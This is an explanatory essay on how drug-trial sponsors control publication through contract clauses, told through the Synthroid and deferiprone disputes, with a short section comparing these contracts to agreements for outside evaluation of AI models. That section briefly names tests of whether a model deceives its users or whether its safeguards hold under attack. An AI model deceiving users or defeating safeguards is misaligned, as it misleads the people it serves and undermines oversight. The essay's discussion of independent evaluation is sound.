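# Sponsor control over publication in clinical trials, and what it teaches about contracts for AI evaluation

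## How a sponsor controls what a study publishes

A clinical trial is a study that assigns people to a drug, device or other treatment and records what happens to them. The sponsor is the company or body that starts, pays for or supplies the trial. For most new drugs, the sponsor is the firm hoping to sell the product, while the doctors who treat the patients and collect the data work for hospitals and universities. The two sides sign a contract called the clinical trial agreement. It covers money, insurance and patient data, and it also sets out who may publish the results, when, and with whose consent.

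That clause can affect doctors who never see it, because they learn about drugs largely from published papers. If favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, the record misleads doctors even when every trial in it is reported honestly. Researchers call this publication bias. Suppose forty trials test a drug that is no better than a placebo. At the usual statistical threshold, about one of them will show a benefit by luck. A doctor who can read only that trial may prescribe the drug, but would dismiss the result after reading all forty. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which companies' trials were published less often than other trials, and in which an outcome's chance of being reported could depend on the direction of the result. Contracts are only one possible cause of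 this bias. Authors also lose interest in null results, and editors have tended to prefer striking ones, so counting restrictive clauses does not measure how many findings were suppressed.

### Who does what in a company-funded trial

The sponsor normally writes the protocol, the document that fixes the trial's design, and is responsible for the trial as a whole. It may hire a contract research organisation to take over jobs such as checking the hospitals' records, but it remains responsible for them. The investigator recruits patients, obtains their consent, treats them under the protocol and records the outcomes. The investigator's university or hospital supplies staff and premises and signs the contract. To protect participants, an ethics board must approve the trial before the first patient enrols. Its voting members should be independent of both the sponsor and the investigator. A regulator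 authorises the trial and later decides, from data the sponsor submits, whether the drug may go on sale. Finally, a journal's editors and outside reviewers judge the manuscript, usually without seeing the contract.

Few rules fix the wording of the publication clause in a trial contract. The good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators in the large drug markets apply, leaves publication policy to the protocol or to "a separate agreement". Neither the guideline nor national regulations prescribe what a trial contract must contain, according to the *Regional template for clinical trial agreement* (2025), a model contract from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). The parties negotiate the clause, and the sponsor usually provides a draft.

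Companies came to fund most drug trials because the law made them prove that their drugs work. In 1962 the US Congress required manufacturers to show this through well-controlled studies before selling a drug, and other countries adopted similar rules. Large trials are expensive, and the firm that will earn the revenue has the most reason to pay. It can also use favourable papers in its marketing. Academic investigators bring in the patients and want publications in return, because their careers depend on them. In 2005 and 2006, according to *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, 56% of the trials in high-impact medical journals had industry funding. The share has not shrunk since, at least among influential trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 such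 trials and found that 409 had industry funding and 303 of those had no other funding.

### The means of control

A sponsor can shape or stop a publication in several ways, and only some of them depend on the publication clause. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) counted contractual restrictions in Denmark in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. They used freedom-of-information requests to get the protocols and related agreements of 42 trials with company involvement that ethics committees had approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Companies were the main or only sponsor of 32 of these trials, and in 29 of the 32 the documents restricted the investigators' right to publish. The sample is small and old, and many of the documents were vague, but the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the sponsors' favour.

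The most basic way for a sponsor to control publication is to own or hold the data, because an investigator who cannot see the full results cannot write them up. The sponsor owned all the data in 20 of the 42 Danish trials, and in 16 more the researchers could not tell who owned it. In a trial run at many hospitals, each investigator has only the records of local patients, so whoever holds the pooled data controls the main paper even if the contract doesn't mention publication.

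A sponsor can also require its written consent before anyone publishes, which lets it stop a paper by not replying. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, a recent protocol for a trial of a spinal-disc graft, bars investigators from disclosing any trial data "without the express prior written consent of the sponsor". The sponsor plans to publish within twelve months of the trial's end, but the protocol leaves that to the sponsor's "sole discretion". The maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid used a consent clause to block a study it had paid for.

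Open-ended review is a less visible form of control. The contract gives the sponsor the right to read a draft before anyone else but sets no deadline for the review, so the sponsor can delay publication without refusing it.

A sponsor can also have its own statisticians run the analysis or pay a writer to draft the paper, so that the academic authors receive results someone else has already interpreted. *Conflict of interest in academic oncology* describes medical writers giving the lead investigator a first draft and the key conclusions. In Siena and colleagues' sample of 600 trials, company analysts took part in 280 and did the whole analysis in 125. Of the 409 trials with company funding, 364 reached conclusions that favoured the sponsored treatment. Slanted reporting could explain that figure, but so could companies choosing promising drugs to test or authors citing favourable results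 more often, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

A sponsor can also stop a trial before it gives a clear answer, which leaves little to publish. In 23 of the 42 trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues examined, the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason, and in eight it could look at the data as they came in. Stopping early can hide a drug's failure, but it can also make a drug look more effective than it is. The same researchers cite a 2010 review in which trials stopped early for benefit overstated the effect by 29%, compared with trials of the same treatment that were not stopped early.

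An investigator threatened with a lawsuit faces the cost of a court case before any judge has read the clause. Apotex, the maker of the blood drug deferiprone, warned the Toronto specialist Nancy Olivieri of legal action. Contracts can make such a threat more credible. Under the PAHO template, the parties accept in advance that a breach of confidentiality causes "irreparable harm", which helps the injured side get an injunction, a court order to stop. In the survey *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials*, 376 researchers had signed contracts for industry-funded trials. Of these, 212 reported restrictive confidentiality clauses in all their contracts, and 72 did not know whether their contracts had such clauses.

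A sponsor can control publication without any contract clause, by denying the next trial to an investigator who publishes an unwelcome result. The pressure is greatest where companies pay for most of the research. In oncology, they supported 78% of randomised trials between 2005 and 2009, and oncologists build their reputations partly by leading trials. A study of contracts would not detect this kind of control, and even a perfect publication clause would not prevent it.

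### Review, redaction and veto

Three rights that a sponsor may hold over a finished manuscript look alike in a contract but have very different effects. They can be told apart by who decides when the sponsor and the investigator disagree. *Prepublication review* lets the sponsor read the manuscript and comment on it before publication, but the investigator may ignore the comments. A *redaction right* lets the sponsor remove specified information from the published text, and the investigator decides the rest. A *veto* lets the sponsor stop publication altogether, including by withholding a consent that the contract requires.

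A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Publications Clause in Contracts*, a page from an online collection of contract wording, gives the sponsor sixty days with the draft and three separate rights. The sponsor may comment, and the institution must consider the comments but "will not be bound to follow them". The sponsor may also ask for a delay of up to 120 days to file patents. Finally, it may have specified confidential information removed, "other than the results of the Study". Without that exception, a sponsor could declare the results themselves confidential.

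Many contracts are less careful, and a weaker right can then become a stronger one. A right to review a draft becomes a right to change it when the investigators must accept the sponsor's comments. They had to do so in 13 of the 42 Danish trials and did not have to in 14. The May 2025 version of the UK's *Model Clinical Trial Agreement*, the standard contract between companies and National Health Service hospitals, required the hospital to incorporate "all reasonable comments". A hospital could dispute whether a comment was reasonable, first through managers, then through mediation, and then in court, but an investigator with a paper to publish may prefer to accept the change.

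A sponsor with the right to remove confidential information from a paper can block the whole paper if the contract defines that information broadly enough. MD+DI's *Clinical trials part 1*, advice in a trade magazine for makers of medical devices, warns that with an "all-encompassing definition" the investigators "could end up with nothing to publish". A sample clause in University of Nevada, Reno's *IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research* can block a paper in a different way. If the sponsor objects that a paper would expose its confidential information, the institution must prevent publication unless that information can be removed without harming the paper's scientific correctness. The clause therefore stops the whole paper if a safety finding makes no sense without, say, an unpublished dosage figure, even though the condition about correctness sounds like a safeguard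 for the science.

Sometimes it is unclear from the wording which right the sponsor has. The PAHO template allows investigators to publish their results, including undesired ones, "as long as this has been agreed in advance with the SPONSOR". This could mean that the parties agree on the terms of publication before the trial starts, or that the sponsor must consent to each paper. A note in the margin says that sponsors may not prohibit researchers from publishing, which supports the first reading, but a sponsor that wanted to block a paper would argue for the second.

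The same vagueness makes it hard to tell how common vetoes are. Kasenda and colleagues collected protocols that ethics boards in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. They planned to count rights to disapprove a paper separately from rights to review it, but the original wording was so ambiguous that they merged the two. Of 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393, or 86%, gave the company at least one of these rights, but that figure may include companies that could review a paper and not stop it. An older Danish study that the same researchers cite found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of 88 trials.

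### What a sponsor may fairly protect

Some of a sponsor's reasons for reviewing a paper before publication are good. In many countries, an inventor who discloses an invention before applying for a patent can lose the right to one, so a company needs time to file. The Nevada clause caps the first delay at three months, while the UK contract allowed up to 180 days from the date the sponsor received the draft, with more in exceptional cases. A company may also have trade secrets to protect. Investigators may need unpublished facts about a drug's composition or manufacture to run a trial, and a company would share less if it could not keep these facts from competitors. A company also knows its product's chemistry and earlier trials better than most investigators do, so it can catch mistakes in a draft.

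The remaining interest concerns trials with many sites. One hospital with thirty of a trial's six hundred patients may see a benefit or a harm that the full results do not confirm, and publishing it early would mislead readers. The official guidance to the UK contract, *Model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA) and Contract Research Organisation Model Clinical Trial Agreement* (2026), gives this as the reason why single sites must wait for the main report. The reasoning is sound as long as the main report appears, but if the sponsor never publishes it, the rule prevents every site from publishing. The May 2025 contract required the sponsor to post results on a public database, but for a drug not yet approved, the time limit began only when the drug went on sale somewhere, so it never began for drugs that failed.

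A deadline, a narrow definition of confidential information and a right to comment would meet all of these interests without giving the sponsor power to suppress the results. Industry lawyers have long known that universities take this view. In *Biotechnology disputes with investigators over publication of clinical trial data* (2001), the law firm Wiggin and Dana told companies to expect universities to accept a short delay for patents but resist suppression or imposed substantive changes.

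### Outside evaluation of AI models

AI developers now have a comparable relationship with outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test their models or review their safety claims. An evaluator may test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, or whether its safeguards hold under attack. Anyone can run some of these tests on a released product, but others require an unreleased model, a version with the safeguards switched off, or records of how the model was trained, and only the developer can provide these. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a serious audit also needs governance records and interviews with staff.

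A developer that opens its systems this far risks leaking trade secrets and information useful to attackers, so it asks for a contract first. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluation agreements are mostly one-off documents whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) attribute this influence to the fact that developers hold the information and so largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators and publication clauses in drug trials both raise the question of who decides whether an unwelcome finding is published. Medicine has responded with journal rules on sponsor control,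 compulsory registration of trials and laws that require sponsors to report results. The question for AI is which of these remedies would work in an evaluation agreement as they are, which would need changing first, and which do not fit.

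## Synthroid: a company blocks a study it paid for

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone for people with hypothyroidism, whose thyroid makes too little. It went on sale in 1958. *Researchers battle manufacturer* (Olson, 1997) reports that by the mid-1990s it had 85% of a US market worth $600 million a year, although cheaper levothyroxine had been available for years. Gaps in regulation helped Synthroid keep that share. US law exempted thyroid medicines from before 1938 from later requirements to prove safety and effectiveness, and Synthroid had entered the market under that exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also set no standard for deciding whether one levothyroxine tablet could replace another. The manufacturer could therefore advertise that nobody had proved a rival product equivalent, and no good trial contradicted it.

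Drummond Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, is the main account of what happened when someone ran that trial. Rennie was close to the dispute because he was the JAMA deputy editor who handled the blocked paper and a member of the university where the trial took place.

### The contract

Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, wanted to show that its drug was better than competing products, so it approached Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Rennie dates the approach to 1987, but a 1996 letter from the consumer group Public Citizen, *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, puts it in March 1986. Dong must have looked like a safe choice, because she had recently published a letter in which she reported that the hormone content of thyroid products varied widely and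 favored two brands, one of them Synthroid. *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas* (Sternberg, 1997) reports that Flint paid $250,000 for the work. Both sides expected the results to favor Synthroid.

The contract, which Dong signed in May 1988, fixed the trial's design and statistical methods. It also made the data confidential, "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university's own rules forbade such a veto. They allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a draft, plus 60 days if it wanted to file a patent. But the university did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine. She was largely right, because UCSF regularly approved company contracts with similar wording, as Public Citizen noted. Rennie also cites a Carnegie Mellon study of university-industry research centres, in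 which 35% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information before publication and 53% let it delay publication.

Boots Pharmaceuticals took over Flint during the study. Its staff visited about three times a year and raised only small problems. In January 1989, when Massachusetts was considering adding a competitor's product to its list of approved drugs, Boots asked for early results from a parallel laboratory comparison of the tablets. Dong's team refused because answering would have broken the code that hid which tablet was which. In December 1990, the researchers sent Boots the main trial's results, which showed no meaningful difference between Synthroid and three cheaper products.

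### What the trial found

Two products are bioequivalent when the same dose of each puts about the same amount of drug into the blood at about the same speed. Researchers test this by taking blood samples after a dose and plotting the concentration over time. The area under the curve gives the total exposure, while the height and timing of the peak show how quickly the body absorbs the drug. They then divide the average for one product by the average for the other, so that a ratio of 1 means no difference. A small trial can only estimate that ratio. The FDA therefore looks at the 90% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and requires the whole interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. (The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so it makes no difference which product goes on top.)

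*Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) compared Synthroid, a rival brand now called Levoxyl, and two generics in 22 women whose hypothyroidism was under control on levothyroxine. Each woman took all four products in random order, for six weeks each, at her usual dose. Because each woman was compared with herself, the trial could detect smaller differences than its size suggests. The women switched products without a drug-free gap, but levothyroxine has a half-life of about a week, so only about 2% of the previous product would have remained after six weeks. The main investigators did not know which product a woman was taking until they had finished the analysis.

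Every pair of products met the FDA's criterion, and the data supported a much narrower range, from 0.95 to 1.07. On average, changing products would alter a patient's exposure by a few per cent. Synthroid produced a faster and higher peak of triiodothyronine, the more active hormone that the body makes from levothyroxine, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.08). Dong and colleagues concluded that the four products were interchangeable for most patients, and that other levothyroxine products would need their own tests. They estimated that replacing Synthroid with the cheaper products could save $356 million a year, which is an upper limit because not every patient would switch.

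### From objections to withdrawal

Over the next four years Boots sent Dong and the university scores of criticisms of the choice of patients, the assays, the statistics and the investigators' ethics. It faulted the team for omitting procedures that the protocol did not require, and attacked statistical methods that it had agreed to. Two university inquiries in 1992 found only minor, easily corrected problems. A department chairman, Leslie Benet, called the company's behaviour "harassment" in a memo. In March 1994 a Boots vice-president, Neil Kurtz, wrote to Dong, the chancellor, all the vice-chancellors and several department heads, arguing that the study was flawed and should not be published. UCSF asked for specific allegations of misconduct that it could investigate, and Boots supplied none. That August the university refused to suppress the paper.

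Dong's team revised the manuscript many times in response to the company's comments before submitting it to JAMA in April 1994. In their covering letter, they named Boots as the funder and said the company was very critical of the study. Five experts reviewed the paper, and some disclosed that they were consultants to Boots. JAMA accepted it in November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995.

That autumn, according to Public Citizen, the company's senior director of medical research, Gilbert Mayor, telephoned Dong's senior co-author, Francis Greenspan, and threatened to sue the university and the authors if the paper came out. The company denied making such threats. A university lawyer told Dong to withdraw the paper and said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. On 13 January, when the article was already in proof, JAMA received Dong's letter withdrawing it because of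 "impending legal action".

In March 1995 the chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion and made it part of its Knoll subsidiary. A few months later Mayor, Kurtz and a former company employee published the trial's results as a 16-page reanalysis in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, a new journal of which Mayor was an associate editor. They did not list the UCSF researchers as authors or thank them. Using Dong's method, they also found that the products appeared bioequivalent. They then corrected for the patients' baseline hormone levels, found differences, and declared the products "therapeutically inequivalent". Journals avoid printing the same results twice, so the article made it harder for Dong to publish hers. The company had also hired private investigators to look for conflicts of interest among the researchers and, as Sternberg reports, for leaks to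 competitors, but they found neither.

### How the paper came out

The dispute became public on 25 April 1996, when the Wall Street Journal (1996) published a long investigation. Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, told the newspaper that he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". A month later Public Citizen took the case to the FDA.

The FDA was already in a dispute with the company over its use of a 1992 article by Mayor and a colleague to promote Synthroid. Mayor and the colleague had compared Synthroid with Levoxyl in healthy volunteers over 48 hours, about a quarter of the drug's half-life. They conceded that a real test of bioequivalence would need longer treatment in patients with hypothyroidism and several measures of thyroid function. In a July 1995 letter, Knoll told the FDA that it knew of no study, published "or even conducted", that met this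 description. The company had had Dong's results for more than four years, and Knoll mentioned them in the letter only to dismiss them. On 7 November 1996 the FDA concluded that Knoll had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's findings.

Eighteen days later Eckert met UCSF's chancellor and agreed not to block the paper. He wrote to JAMA that many doctors had accepted the newspaper's account as fact and should be able to judge the study for themselves. He added that the company had come to understand the importance of academic freedom. Given the dates, pressure from the regulator and bad publicity more likely changed the company's mind. JAMA published the paper on 16 April 1997, unchanged in content from the 1995 proofs, alongside an apology from Knoll and a separate letter from the company disputing the conclusions.

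### Was the study flawed?

Eckert's defence depends on whether the trial was sound, since a bad trial could have led doctors to switch patients to the wrong dose. The FDA's *Synthroid Meeting Minutes* (1997) record Knoll's objections from December 1996. The company said the investigators had not first established that the tablets contained equivalent amounts of hormone, and that their assay varied by 10 to 14%. It said 17 patients lacked the two earlier hormone tests that the protocol required for entry. It also complained that the investigators had not controlled for food, that tablet counts showed patients had missed doses, and that nobody had properly assessed symptoms.

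Several of these faults, if real, would mostly have added random error. Random error widens confidence intervals, which makes bioequivalence harder to show, yet the trial showed it easily.

The dispute over baseline correction is more serious, because hormone from a patient's own thyroid can make two products look more alike than they are. Suppose one tablet adds 70 units of hormone to the blood, another adds 56, and the patient's own gland adds 30. The second tablet supplies 20% less hormone than the first, but the second total is only 14% lower, at 86 units instead of 100. Public Citizen replied that replacement treatment largely shuts down the gland, and that a blood test cannot distinguish the body's hormone from the tablet's. The women in this trial were already taking levothyroxine and never stopped, so subtracting a baseline would also have removed some of the drug. Knoll's correction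 produced negative hormone levels for some measurements, which are biologically impossible.

Leonard Wartofsky, an endocrinologist at the Washington Hospital Center, made the broader scientific case against the study in *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations* (1997). Wartofsky called the study's design and execution flawed and criticised JAMA for publishing it. The main complaint was that Dong's paper gave little data on thyrotropin, or TSH, the pituitary hormone doctors measure to adjust the dose. TSH rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much. Wartofsky argued that even if the products were bioequivalent, it would be premature to call them interchangeable. The FDA's minutes list Wartofsky among those representing Knoll at the December meeting, which is a reason to read the critique with care but does not show that it is wrong.

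After the TSH results became available, Katz and Scherger (1998) used them to criticise the study in *Levothyroxine Bioequivalence*. In each of the four periods, between 8 and 11 of the 21 women whose TSH was normal at the start had an abnormal reading, which is a lot for a treatment that depends on a steady dose. Schellhase and Ellsworth, who had reviewed Dong's paper favourably, pointed out that the figures did not show how far the readings were out of range, or that Synthroid was any less variable than the other products. Without a breakdown by product, the figures also cannot show that switching caused the abnormal readings. Both pairs favoured closer monitoring when a patient changes products. Rennie, too, conceded that individual TSH values had differed although the averages were similar, and that some doctors might therefore doubt whether bioequivalence was the right test for a patient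 who is switching.

The study therefore supported bioequivalence better than interchangeability, and the critics had a reasonable point about interchangeability. Other scientists could examine that point only after the paper and the TSH results came out. Until then, only the company could publish its analysis.

### The lawsuits and the drug afterwards

Consumers and insurers began suing Knoll in April 1996. They alleged that the company had kept Synthroid's price high by suppressing the study, not that the drug was unsafe. Knoll agreed to a first settlement in 1997 without admitting wrongdoing, according to The Pharma Letter's *Knoll to settle Synthroid lawsuit*. *Synthroid Marketing*, a page from Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, reports that a federal judge approved a revised settlement in August 2000, with $87.4 million for consumers. Families USA's *Collusion and Anticompetitive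 Practices* (2004) puts the consumers' share at $107 million and lists another $45.5 million for insurers and other payers, more than $45 million for state attorneys general and $27.5 million for pharmacy organisations. With either figure for consumers, the total exceeded $200 million but was less than half the size of the market in 1999 alone, which Families USA puts at $477 million. The settlements may therefore have cost Knoll no more than it gained from the delay.

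According to the FDA, manufacturers recalled 100 million levothyroxine tablets between 1990 and 1997 for problems such as low potency and instability. The American Thyroid Association (2012) recounts that in 1997 the FDA concluded that no levothyroxine on the market, including Synthroid, had been proved consistently potent and stable, and required every manufacturer to submit a full application. This was a problem for both sides of the earlier argument, because Synthroid's makers had promoted it as the reliable choice, and a trial like Dong's can compare only the batches it tests. Knoll asked for an exemption, and Drug Topics' *Abbott must prove Synthroid's safety and efficacy to FDA* (2001) reports that the FDA refused.

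By October 2004 the FDA listed generic equivalents for every brand of levothyroxine. Three endocrine societies objected that year that the FDA's method for judging equivalence ignored both TSH and the body's own hormone, according to *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine*, so the scientific dispute outlasted the lawsuits. Doctors were also slow to change their habits, and Synthroid still had 82% of levothyroxine prescriptions in March 2005, according to Public Citizen's *Testimony on Levothyroxine Sodium (Synthroid) Therapeutic Equivalence*. If the study had been published earlier, the company might therefore have lost fewer sales than it feared.

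### Where the control worked

The consent clause stopped the paper even though no court ever ruled on it. The university's first lawyer on the case, Joe Cowan, had told Dong that the clause would not prevent publication and that the university would defend her. In his view, the company had chosen to work with a university and knew that university researchers had a duty to publish. Cowan's successor read the contract literally and concluded that Dong had signed her rights away.

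The clause also restricted discussion of the study as well as publication. Greenspan could not discuss the study with colleagues at a meeting of the American Thyroid Association. Even in December 1996, after agreeing to publication, Knoll was still considering whether to let the investigators talk to the FDA about their own trial. The clause caused only part of the delay. Dong submitted the paper more than three years after Boots received the results, and much of that time went to answering objections. The university's 30-day limit on comments would have shortened that stage. The veto then delayed the accepted paper by another 27 months.

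Money made the clause harder to challenge. With the sale of Boots approaching, the university feared "significant damages" if publication reduced Synthroid's value. The company also funded people who might have spoken up for Dong. Knoll supplied more than 60% of the American Thyroid Association's commercial sponsorship, and the association's members narrowly voted against asking the company to release the paper. Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts to review it who had no financial ties to the company. Sponsorship may not have decided the vote, since the members could not read the paper, but the association later took steps to depend less on corporate sponsors.

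The university could have changed the outcome by supporting its researchers. Before anyone published, it could have asked a court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on what the contract meant. When UCSF raised the idea, the researchers expected a long court battle and feared having to defend themselves alone afterwards, so the plan went no further. California law required the university to defend its employees, but its lawyers believed that publishing against their advice would release it from that duty. Rennie doubted that Boots would have sued a university that supported its staff, because of the bad publicity. In the autumn of 1995 UCSF urged its researchers not to sign such clauses, and in 2001 medical journal editors adopted a rule on sponsor control. But Dong had already signed her contract and needed someone to share the legal risk. The university refused her request for an internal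 hearing in the autumn of 1995.

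## Deferiprone: Nancy Olivieri, Apotex and a warning to patients

While Dong's paper on Synthroid was still unpublished, a second dispute over a sponsor's power to keep results secret began in Toronto. Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases at the city's Hospital for Sick Children, had concluded that the experimental drug deferiprone was losing its effect in many patients. Apotex, the Canadian company developing the drug, disagreed and threatened legal action if Olivieri told the patients. The most detailed account comes from a three-member inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) commissioned in 1999. Its October 2001 report quotes the contracts and letters at length.

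### The disease and the drug

People with thalassaemia major inherit a fault in the production of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They become severely anaemic and need regular transfusions. Each transfusion adds iron, which the body cannot easily excrete, so it builds up in the liver and heart and is eventually fatal. The most accurate measure of this buildup is the concentration of iron in the liver, usually taken from a biopsy. The risk of early death rises when the liver contains more than 15 milligrams of iron per gram of dry tissue, according to *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity*, which Olivieri published in 2019.

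A chelator is a drug that binds iron so the body can get rid of it. The standard chelator, deferoxamine, had turned a fatal disease into a chronic one, but patients had to take it by slow infusion under the skin, and some could not or would not keep it up. Patients could swallow deferiprone, also known as L1, but it had dangers of its own. In 1989 a London patient taking it developed agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells. *Deferiprone and Iron–Maltol*, a 2023 history of the drug, says large companies took little interest because rich countries had so few thalassaemia patients.

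Olivieri began a pilot study of deferiprone in Toronto in 1989 with public money. When the Medical Research Council rejected an application for a larger trial, its reviewers suggested a scheme that matched industry funding. Olivieri's co-investigator, Gideon Koren, then approached Apotex through Michael Spino, a colleague who had just joined the company. In April 1995 Olivieri, Koren and others reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the drug had lowered liver iron, or kept it at a safe level, in all 21 patients they had followed.

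### Three trials, three contracts

Apotex sponsored three trials of the drug, each under its own contract, and the later argument about secrecy depends on keeping them apart.

| Trial | Patients | Contract | Limits on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial (LA-01) | 66, assigned to deferiprone or deferoxamine | April 1993 | Apotex's consent required during the contract and for one year afterwards |
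| Long-term trial (LA-03) | The pilot-study patients, who had not managed to stay on deferoxamine | October 1995 | None in the contract; the protocol let Apotex review drafts |
| International safety trial (LA-02) | Mostly in Italy, with Olivieri as a paid consultant | June 1995 | Apotex's consent required during the contract and for three years afterwards |

The 1993 clause let Apotex block publication for a limited time. It made everything the investigators learned "secret and confidential", and allowed disclosure to regulators only to get the drug approved. The hospital's ethics board never saw the clause. The board had approved the trial's protocol, which encouraged publication and gave Apotex only the right to review work before it was published. Olivieri later called signing the contract a "very, very naïve mistake", but the university would probably have approved it, because until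 2001 its policy let sponsors ban publication for twelve months.

The contract for the long-term trial contained no such clause, and it replaced any earlier agreement about those patients. Both risks that Olivieri later reported came from their data. If the CAUT committee read the contracts correctly, Apotex had no contractual basis for threatening to sue over either one. The company's warning letter also cited the trial protocols, but the only right these gave it over publications was to review them. Olivieri's first lawyers never used this argument, and other lawyers noticed it only in 2000. So for four years, whatever effect the threats had depended on a clause that may not have applied.

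### The first warning

In January 1995 the investigators saw that liver iron had levelled off higher than they expected in six of the 21 long-term patients. By August, ten showed a weaker response. Apotex proposed a cheaper protocol that dropped the annual liver-iron measurements, arguing that the drug's effect was already established. Olivieri refused, and over the following months she withdrew eight patients from the trial.

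In February 1996 Olivieri and Gary Brittenham, an American expert on iron metabolism, presented an analysis of 19 patients. Seven had liver iron in the desirable range and three had rising levels. The other nine had stabilised at levels that were too high, six of them above 7 milligrams per gram and three above 15. Spino, by then an Apotex vice-president, thought that about 75% of the patients were responding adequately. The two sides probably disagreed about how to judge the nine whose iron had stabilised. Stabilising a patient's iron at a harmful level is a partial success compared with no treatment, but a failure if the aim is to prevent organ damage.

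Spino at first agreed that the ethics board should see the data. Two days later he called a report premature and said it might alarm the board unduly. Olivieri offered to attach the company's letters to the report, which she sent to the board in March. On 9 April the board's chair, Stanley Zlotkin, instructed her to revise the patients' consent forms and to inform their doctors and the Canadian regulator. Apotex objected that the full board had not met, although the rules allowed the chair to act alone in special circumstances.

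Olivieri submitted the new forms on 20 May, with the statement that iron had stayed at acceptable levels "in only a minority of patients". On 24 May Apotex ended both Toronto trials, asked for its drug back and warned Olivieri and Koren that it would pursue all legal remedies if they disclosed anything without its consent. In a voicemail the same day, Spino told Olivieri that she would face legal action if she passed on the statement about a minority of patients.

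Apotex told the regulator that the last straw had been Olivieri's wish to change the consent form, and Spino wrote to Brittenham that "we could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". In 1998, when it was applying for licences, Apotex said instead that the main reason was that Olivieri had violated the trial protocols. The CAUT committee took no position on whether there had been serious violations, but it pointed out that, until the revised forms arrived, Apotex had been negotiating to extend the randomised trial.

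Ending the trials also cut off patients who were doing well on the drug. In June the university's dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, brokered a deal for Apotex to supply the drug through Canada's emergency release programme. The programme lets a doctor give an unapproved drug to individual patients. Olivieri agreed to treat the patients if they knew about the risk and accepted regular monitoring. By late July they had been told about the risk.

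Unlike Dong, Olivieri had a legal backer, the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors. Its lawyers wanted to keep her out of court, so they advised her to tell Apotex before each disclosure and wait for a reply, which slowed every disclosure. In August they agreed to cover a meeting with the regulator, because the law arguably required her to report the findings to it. They agreed to cover a scientific presentation only after the regulator declined to promise that it would alert other countries where patients were taking deferiprone. Olivieri presented the findings at the American Society of Hematology that December.

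### The second warning

Just before that talk, Brittenham read a study in which a chemically similar chelator had worsened liver fibrosis, or scarring, in animals loaded with iron. Olivieri had some of the Toronto patients' biopsy slides faxed to the meeting, and several appeared to show worsening fibrosis too. A liver pathologist, Ross Cameron, then reviewed serial biopsies from 19 long-term patients, rechecked the analysis, and concluded in early February 1997 that deferiprone was the probable cause of the scarring.

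This time Olivieri ignored the lawyers' advice to wait and told Apotex and the first group of patients on the same day, 4 February. A week later the company's lawyers wrote that the finding was not scientifically valid, that it would injure Apotex's business, and that Olivieri should not pass it on to patients or their doctors. The report went to regulators in Canada, the United States, Italy and India on 24 February. On legal advice Olivieri withdrew several conference abstracts about the liver risk, but she presented the risk at a meeting in Malta in April after learning that Koren and an Apotex employee would present the same trials there as evidence that the drug was safe and effective. The full paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998, the same month the dispute became public.

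The hospital and the university had done little to help until then. Aberman asked Apotex to stop its threats, but they continued, and the hospital regarded the contract as a legal matter that it did not want to get involved in. Both institutions had other reasons to stay out of the dispute. Olivieri was fighting hospital managers over plans to move sickle cell care to regional hospitals. The university was negotiating a donation from Apotex, and in the spring of 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. The donation gave the university a motive for caution, but that doesn't prove it determined how the university acted.

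On 6 January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as director of its programme for inherited haemoglobin disorders, without a hearing, and ordered her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns in public. Foreign scientists, the faculty association and finally the university intervened. Under an agreement of 25 January, Olivieri regained authority over the patients' care and research. The hospital also promised, as it could have done in the summer of 1996, to pay for her defence if Apotex sued over past events and the doctors' association would not pay.

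### Two inquiries

The hospital's board of trustees had commissioned a review in September 1998 from Arnold Naimark, a former president of the University of Manitoba. Olivieri refused to take part, partly because Apotex had donated to the university while he was president. Naimark reported in December and faulted Olivieri for failing to tell the ethics board promptly about the liver risk. He also criticized the hospital. "Its policy infrastructure was weak," he said, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Drug Trials Controversy* records.

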